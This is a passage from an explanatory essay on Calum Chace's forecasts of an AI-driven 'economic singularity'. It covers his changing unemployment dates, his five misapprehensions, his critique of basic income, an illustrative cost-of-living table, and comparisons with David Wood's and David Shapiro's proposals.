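Lemire suggested a more practical test, in which software has to learn an unfamiliar video game within minutes, without first practising on thousands of others. The games can be simple, and the software only has to play them as well as a five-year-old. This test is closer to what an employer needs than the chair example, because the machine has to act on what it understands.

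Chace had written in his book that it was hard to believe better image recognition and speech, perhaps with common sense as well, would not have a "profound" effect on the job market within a decade. Hanson also offered to bet against such an effect. He has been right about jobs so far. Machines improved at least as much as Chace expected, but according to the discussion paper, the world's largest economies were close to full employment in mid-2026.

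### When he expects it

In September 2015, Chace expected technological unemployment within three decades, or by about 2045. In 2019 he thought that half the population or more would be unemployable in "maybe" 30 years, or about 2049. He told Geist in December 2024 that a jobless future would probably arrive before 2050 and could arrive by 2040, and that large language models had brought his dates forward. His *Forbes* column calls 2040 "a very reasonable possibility". The mid-2026 paper says it may happen in the 2030s.

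To his credit, Chace has not simply pushed his forecasts back as time passed. He has also made them bolder, since in 2019 he meant half the population and he now means the vast majority. But none of the dates has arrived, and his claim of a "reasonable possibility" would be hard to disprove.

The leaders of the largest AI companies have suggested that the economic singularity could come this decade. Chace thinks it will take longer, because people need time to work out how to use new technology.

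### The five As

In his *Forbes* column, Chace (2025) lists five common misapprehensions about the economic singularity:

- **Automation:** the belief that machines can't cause lasting unemployment because they never have before.
- **Aims:** the belief that life without a job has no meaning. Chace cites a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people in which only 20 per cent found a meaningful connection in their work. He also points to aristocrats, comfortable retired people and children, who all manage without jobs.
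- **Awesome:** the belief that the end of jobs would be bad. Chace thinks it could free people to learn, travel and pursue their own projects, although some would get bored and drink too much.
- **Abundance:** the belief that a universal basic income would solve the problem of how people without wages are to live. Chace wants something more generous, and thinks very low prices would make it affordable.
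- **Avalanche:** the belief that jobs will disappear gradually, one profession at a time.

His examples under "Aims" are weaker than he thinks. Aristocrats and comfortable retired people have money and a respected place in society, and children have adults to look after them. These examples show that people can live well without a job when they have other support, but a person who loses a job at 40 may have neither the income nor the respect.

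The avalanche is the most unusual of the five. Chace argues that as long as there are some jobs only people can do, demand will grow and nearly everyone will be able to find one. He gave Geist the deliberately cartoonish example of a world in which everybody is a plumber. Then machines learn plumbing too, and employment falls from nearly full to almost none within a few months.

But if the world were full of plumbers, they would probably be paid badly, so people could become poor long before they became unemployed. Wood similarly says on dw2 that there is no guarantee the remaining jobs will be numerous or well paid. He thinks rising inequality may already be an early wave of the economic singularity. The number of horses also declined gradually. According to Commonweal, there were about 20 million in 1915 and still four and a half million in 1959.

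### What the evidence from 2026 shows

The discussion paper says that AI is making some people much more productive but is not yet taking over whole jobs at scale. It also cites an academic forecast that labour force participation will fall permanently by 2050, but only by 13 per cent. In November 2026, Quiggin thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected than that it would take over the economy, but he added that nobody could tell for sure.

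According to the podcast Future Around & Find Out, which interviewed Chace in 2026, the big AI companies and their investors used to warn that AI would take all the jobs, and would now rather people stopped talking about it. But Zhou reports that "AI steals my job" became a hotly debated issue in many states during the American midterm elections.

Low unemployment doesn't show whether Chace is right, because he expects nearly full employment until just before the collapse, and Hanson would expect low unemployment too. A better test is whether we see what Chace calls the Churn, a period of "a decade or three" before mass unemployment in which people have to retrain and change jobs more and more often. If the economic singularity is coming in about 2040, the Churn should begin by 2030 at the latest, and people should start changing occupation more often.

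## What does Chace think should be done when work disappears?

Chace thinks governments will have to tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone else a comfortable income. He hopes this will be affordable because automation should make most of what people buy very cheap. He admits that nobody has a plan for getting there, and since 2017 he has been trying to persuade others to make one.

### Why he thinks UBI is not enough

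In 2015, many people who worried about automation saw UBI as the solution and American politics as the obstacle. Chace admired the software entrepreneur Martin Ford's book *The Rise of the Robots*, but thought Ford seemed daunted by how fiercely Americans would resist anything that looked like socialism. Chace expected Americans to accept UBI quickly once it was undeniable that most of them would be unemployable.

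The Covid pandemic gives this some support. In his mid-2026 discussion paper, Chace calls the furlough schemes and direct payments of those years the largest experiment yet in something like UBI. They kept people fed, but governments spent trillions of dollars and could not have kept paying for much longer. Paying people who will never work again is also a bigger step, because voters knew the pandemic payments were temporary and governments expected to tax the recipients once they were back at work.

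Chace was more worried about what would come after UBI, including how society would decide who gets the beachfront houses and Aston Martins if nobody earned a wage, and where people would find meaning. He told Roell that the most important problem was a new type of inequality. The few people who owned the AIs would soon own nearly everything else and be the first to get technologies that improve the mind and body, and they might "quickly become a different species".

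He took this fear from the historian Yuval Harari, who said humanity might divide into "the gods and the useless". Chace found the phrase brutal but took the danger seriously. He thought the owners would be immensely tempted to separate themselves from everyone else, first economically and then physically and mentally.

Chace worries less than he used to about whether people will find meaning without work. In 2015 he listed it among the "massive problems", but by 2025 he counted that worry as one of five misapprehensions.

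In his *Forbes* column, Chace also objects to the words "universal" and "basic" in "universal basic income". People's needs differ, so he thinks a single mother with a disabled child should get more than a young person starting out. He also thinks an economy in which machines do all the jobs should be able to offer more than a basic income. The first objection is to equal payments rather than universal ones, since a state could pay everyone the same minimum and add to it for people with greater needs.

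The cost of a basic income is a harder problem. Chace agrees with the economist John Kay that a basic income is either too low to live on or too expensive to provide, so he proposes making living cheaper.

### From the death of capitalism to luxury capitalism

Chace originally gave a different answer. In 2015 he doubted that capitalism would keep working after automation, and wrote that we would need "an entirely new form of economy". The first subtitle of *The Economic Singularity* also referred to the "death of capitalism". In an interview with the investment firm Seedcamp, he said we should aim for a world in which machines are so efficient that "we don't have to pay for anything".

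In the later subtitle, Chace promises "fully automated luxury capitalism" instead. He adapted the phrase from *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, Aaron Bastani's Marxist book about the same abundance. Chace would rather leave the machines with their private owners and tax them, because wholly socialised economies have performed badly. He also points out that nationalisation would give the machines to a handful of governments, while people all over the world would need the income.

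He has also dropped the idea that everything should be free. In the 2026 paper he imagines people generally agreeing that goods should still have prices, because prices are the best way to regulate demand and prevent waste. This answers the question about beachfront houses, though uncomfortably, since the richest people would get them.

It is less clear how much capitalism would survive. In the same paper, Chace says that more central planning "seems inevitable" under full automation, and asks how to keep corruption out of it. Luxury capitalism is described there as what people resisting central planning advocate.

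### What would a good life cost?

In London Futurists' *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025), Chace explained how he expects living costs to fall. He said human workers account for a third to a half of the cost of producing most things. Machines would remove that cost, energy would become almost free, and AI would make production more efficient. A middle-class American standard of living would then be cheap, so the tax needed to give it to everyone would not be onerous. His model is Spotify, which has made music almost free, and he says we need to invent "Clothify" and "Constructify".

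The savings from replacing workers with machines add up along the supply chain. This matters because cutting the price of everything by a third or a half would not be enough to make life cheap. Suppose wages are half of a baker's costs, and flour, ovens and power are the other half. If wages are also half of the suppliers' costs, replacing the workers at both stages with machines that cost almost nothing to run cuts the cost of bread by three quarters. Doing the same at earlier stages cuts it further. The remaining cost is mostly payment to whoever owns the land, the raw materials and the machines.

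The table shows what this might mean for an American household that spends $60,000 a year. The figures are illustrative and assume that automation cuts the price of everything it can affect by 90 per cent. The last column also assumes that the cost of land doubles.

| Yearly spending | Now | After automation | If land also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, clothes and household goods | $12,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
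| Energy and transport | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Health care, education and other services | $17,000 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Building and repairing the home | $6,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Land under the home | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Other things in fixed supply | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $19,500 | $31,500 |

Chace's idea works well in the middle column. The household lives as it did before on about a third of the money, so the state has to raise much less tax. But land and other things in fixed supply now make up about three quarters of the budget. Even if machines made everything else free, the household would still need $15,000.

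Land might become more expensive, because people with money left over after buying cheap food and clothes could bid against each other for homes. The owners of the machines could outbid them all. But people without jobs don't need to live near an office, so land in expensive cities might become cheaper, though houses on the beach wouldn't.

Prices also fall only if the companies pass on their savings. In the 2026 paper, Chace imagines AI companies making "astonishing" profits and earning a substantial share of the world's income within months. Profits that large would mean that customers were still paying far more than the products cost to make. Competition could bring prices down, but it would also shrink the profits that governments were hoping to tax, so cheaper goods would leave less tax revenue to help pay for a good life.

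None of this deals with the fear of a divided humanity. Chace accepts that luxury capitalism would probably leave much greater inequality than we have now. He told Shapiro that people wouldn't mind too much if they all lived well, and admitted that this might sound Panglossian. They might well accept that others have more luxuries. But in 2015 he worried that owners might use their wealth to become smarter than everyone else, and a comfortable income for everyone doesn't prevent that. This matters more if people eventually merge with machines, as he hopes, because the owners could do so first.

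### Could panic come before unemployment?

Chace thinks that fear of losing work could do serious damage before the work disappears. In *Don't panic*, an undated essay from around 2017, he argued that self-driving vehicles would set off this fear, because people can ignore an automatic translation service but not a lorry with nobody in it. Most people would know someone who used to drive for a living, and would realise that their own jobs might be next. He expected that, without a convincing plan and competent leaders, there would be a panic that made Brexit and the election of Donald Trump look minor.

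Chace predicted that fully self-driving vehicles would go on sale within a decade, and perhaps within five years. Companies would lay off their drivers over the following decade, leaving very few professional drivers after 15 or 20 years (about 2032 to 2037). He expected the panic to come in "a decade or so" (about 2027).

Self-driving vehicles work, but they have spread more slowly than Chace expected. In September 2025, he listed driving among the jobs that machines had fully taken over "in some environments". The deadline for his forecast about professional drivers is still years away. But according to his discussion paper, AI was not yet replacing whole jobs at scale in mid-2026, so the mass layoffs he expected to cause the panic had not begun.

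Chace had already conceded part of this in January 2025. He said he had expected self-driving cars to spread quickly and get everybody's attention, and that they had done neither. Waymo was already running driverless taxis, but he understood that it would not offer rides in its next city, Miami, until 2026. Shapiro, who used to work in automation, replied that getting approval usually takes longer than solving the technical problems. Ordinary cars needed traffic lights, seat belts and drink-driving laws before societies could live with them.

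Chace was right that people might become alarmed about their jobs while they still had work, but he was wrong about the cause. Language models worried people more than self-driving cars did, although he had thought software was too easy to ignore.

The argument also fits badly with his later view that nearly everyone will be able to find work until machines can do the last human jobs. If that is right, most drivers who lose their jobs will find others. Their friends will see them change careers, which is unpleasant but not obviously a sign that work is about to end.

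### Trying to get people to plan

The think tank that Chace helped found in 2017 was at first called the Economic Singularity Club. Its first tangible project was *Stories from 2045*, a collection of short stories that Chace edited. When the think tank launched the book at the Reform Club in London in January 2019, a small robot called Sparky read out a story that an AI had written. Chace admits on the book's page that the AI's story was not very good. Two thirds of the stories by humans are positive, because he thinks Hollywood has already supplied enough dystopias. He wanted the book to make mass unemployment feel real to politicians and to encourage readers to come up with their own solutions.

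The mid-2026 discussion paper also uses a story, set in 2033. You supervise AI agents for a living. Your job has changed four times in the past year, twice in the year before and once in the year before that. Then, on the same day, Anthropic, Google and Mistral release models with adult common sense. Companies that use them can dismiss nearly all their staff, and their competitors have to copy them or go bust. Within months, machines have replaced people in most jobs in the developed world.

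Some countries ban the new models, but most give in within a year because their economies can't compete. Two countries nationalise their AI companies, and others regulate theirs heavily. One owner fights back, but only the people he is paying support him. In 2034 the owners of two AI companies hand the companies over to their governments and become folk heroes.

Chace presents this as one possible scenario, and the paper contains more questions than proposals. His main proposals are that:

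- AI companies should share their gains with the whole population.
- Payments should depend on what people need.
- Countries that have large AI companies should send money to countries that don't.
- Governments should plan the transition as well as the economy that follows it.

Chace leaves open who should design the system, how much of it AIs should run and whether voters would accept such large transfers. In the story, countries try different ways of sharing the money. Some succeed and some fail, but he doesn't describe any of them.

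Chace also makes the politics easy. In his story, presidents are stronger than plutocrats, and some plutocrats give their companies away. Yet one of the paper's 12 questions is whether voters can keep their power when the economy no longer needs them. If they can't, it is hard to see why the governments in his story would keep acting for them. The Covid comparison does not help much, because in 2020 governments still needed people to go back to work.

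### How Wood's answer differs

In an essay on dw2, David Wood lists six ways people might respond to the economic singularity:

- Disbelieve it, and assume that new jobs will turn up as they always have.
- Accept it, and try to be one of the winners. Wood warns that your own skills may become obsolete too, and that your family may be among the losers.
- Resist it by keeping machines out of workplaces. People would then pay more for worse health care and education.
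- Steer it by building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson recommends. Wood thinks this would need worldwide agreement, because companies that kept their workers would lose business to companies that didn't.
- Simplify, and live with less technology, rather as the Amish do. These communities would have little to trade for modern medicine when they needed it.
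- Enhance the economy, by changing how society shares what the machines produce.

Wood chooses the last, and his version is close to Chace's. He wants governments' main economic goal to be lowering the price of everything people need for a good life, and he wants them to celebrate when prices fall instead of when output rises. He would pay everyone an unconditional income, with extra money for people who have special needs, study or do community service. He is more specific than Chace about funding, and suggests a carbon tax, higher taxes on extreme wealth and charges for companies that profit from public assets.

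They disagree more about when to start and how far to trust governments. Wood thinks automation is already leaving people behind, so he wants to start helping them now. He also wants a mixed economy, with free markets under strong democratic oversight. In the comments, Chace asked what would happen if, as seemed likely, not all governments were "the paragons of virtue" Wood hoped for. Wood replied that political failures are a reason to improve government, just as market failures are a reason to improve markets. Chace's question is a good one, but it also applies to his own plan, which relies on governments to tax the most powerful companies in the world and spend the money fairly.

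### Shapiro's case for owning the machines

David Shapiro, an American writer and YouTuber, thinks people should own a share of the machines as well as receive money from the state. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, he says households get their income from wages, government payments and capital. If wages disappear and people depend on government payments, the government "can turn the tap off". People who own voting shares in data centres and robotics companies have some control as well as an income.

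His main proposal is a national wealth fund protected by the constitution, so that politicians can't raid it. Companies could pay part of their taxes in shares, for example 1 per cent of the company each year for ten years. He would also give every young person some capital and make it easier for employees to take over the companies they work for.

Chace objects that capital "tends to get lumpy", meaning that a few people end up with most of it. He thinks Marx was wrong about revolution in the West because most people there had a decent income, even though they owned little capital. If everyone had to live on capital alone, most people might soon have very little. A protected fund would partly address this problem, because nobody could sell their share or lose it in a bad investment.

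A fund would have to be enormous, though. Alaska's fund, built on oil money, paid each resident $1,702 in 2024, according to Shapiro in *Post-Labor Economics Update*. A family of four would have received $6,808, about a third of the cheaper budget in the table above and only 11 per cent of what that household spends now.

The two men's views have moved closer together. In 2025 Shapiro compared redistribution to alimony, saying it would last only until somebody found a market solution. He now thinks some form of UBI will probably have to be permanent, although he doesn't want it to be most of anyone's income. Chace has not ruled out wider ownership, but he still expects most redistribution to come through taxes.

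Chace and Shapiro differ most over why the owners would agree to share. Chace told Shapiro that people would probably find a new system once they saw that everyone was about to lose their jobs within "one, two, three years", because humanity is good at reinventing itself when it has to. Shapiro has become much gloomier. In *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society*, he fears that the owners will use robots and automated surveillance to wall themselves off, which is close to what Chace feared in 2015. He says workers can still stop production by refusing to work, but are losing that power as machines replace them. If he is right, people should bargain for their share while employers still need them, because they may have little left to bargain with by the time Chace's crisis arrives.
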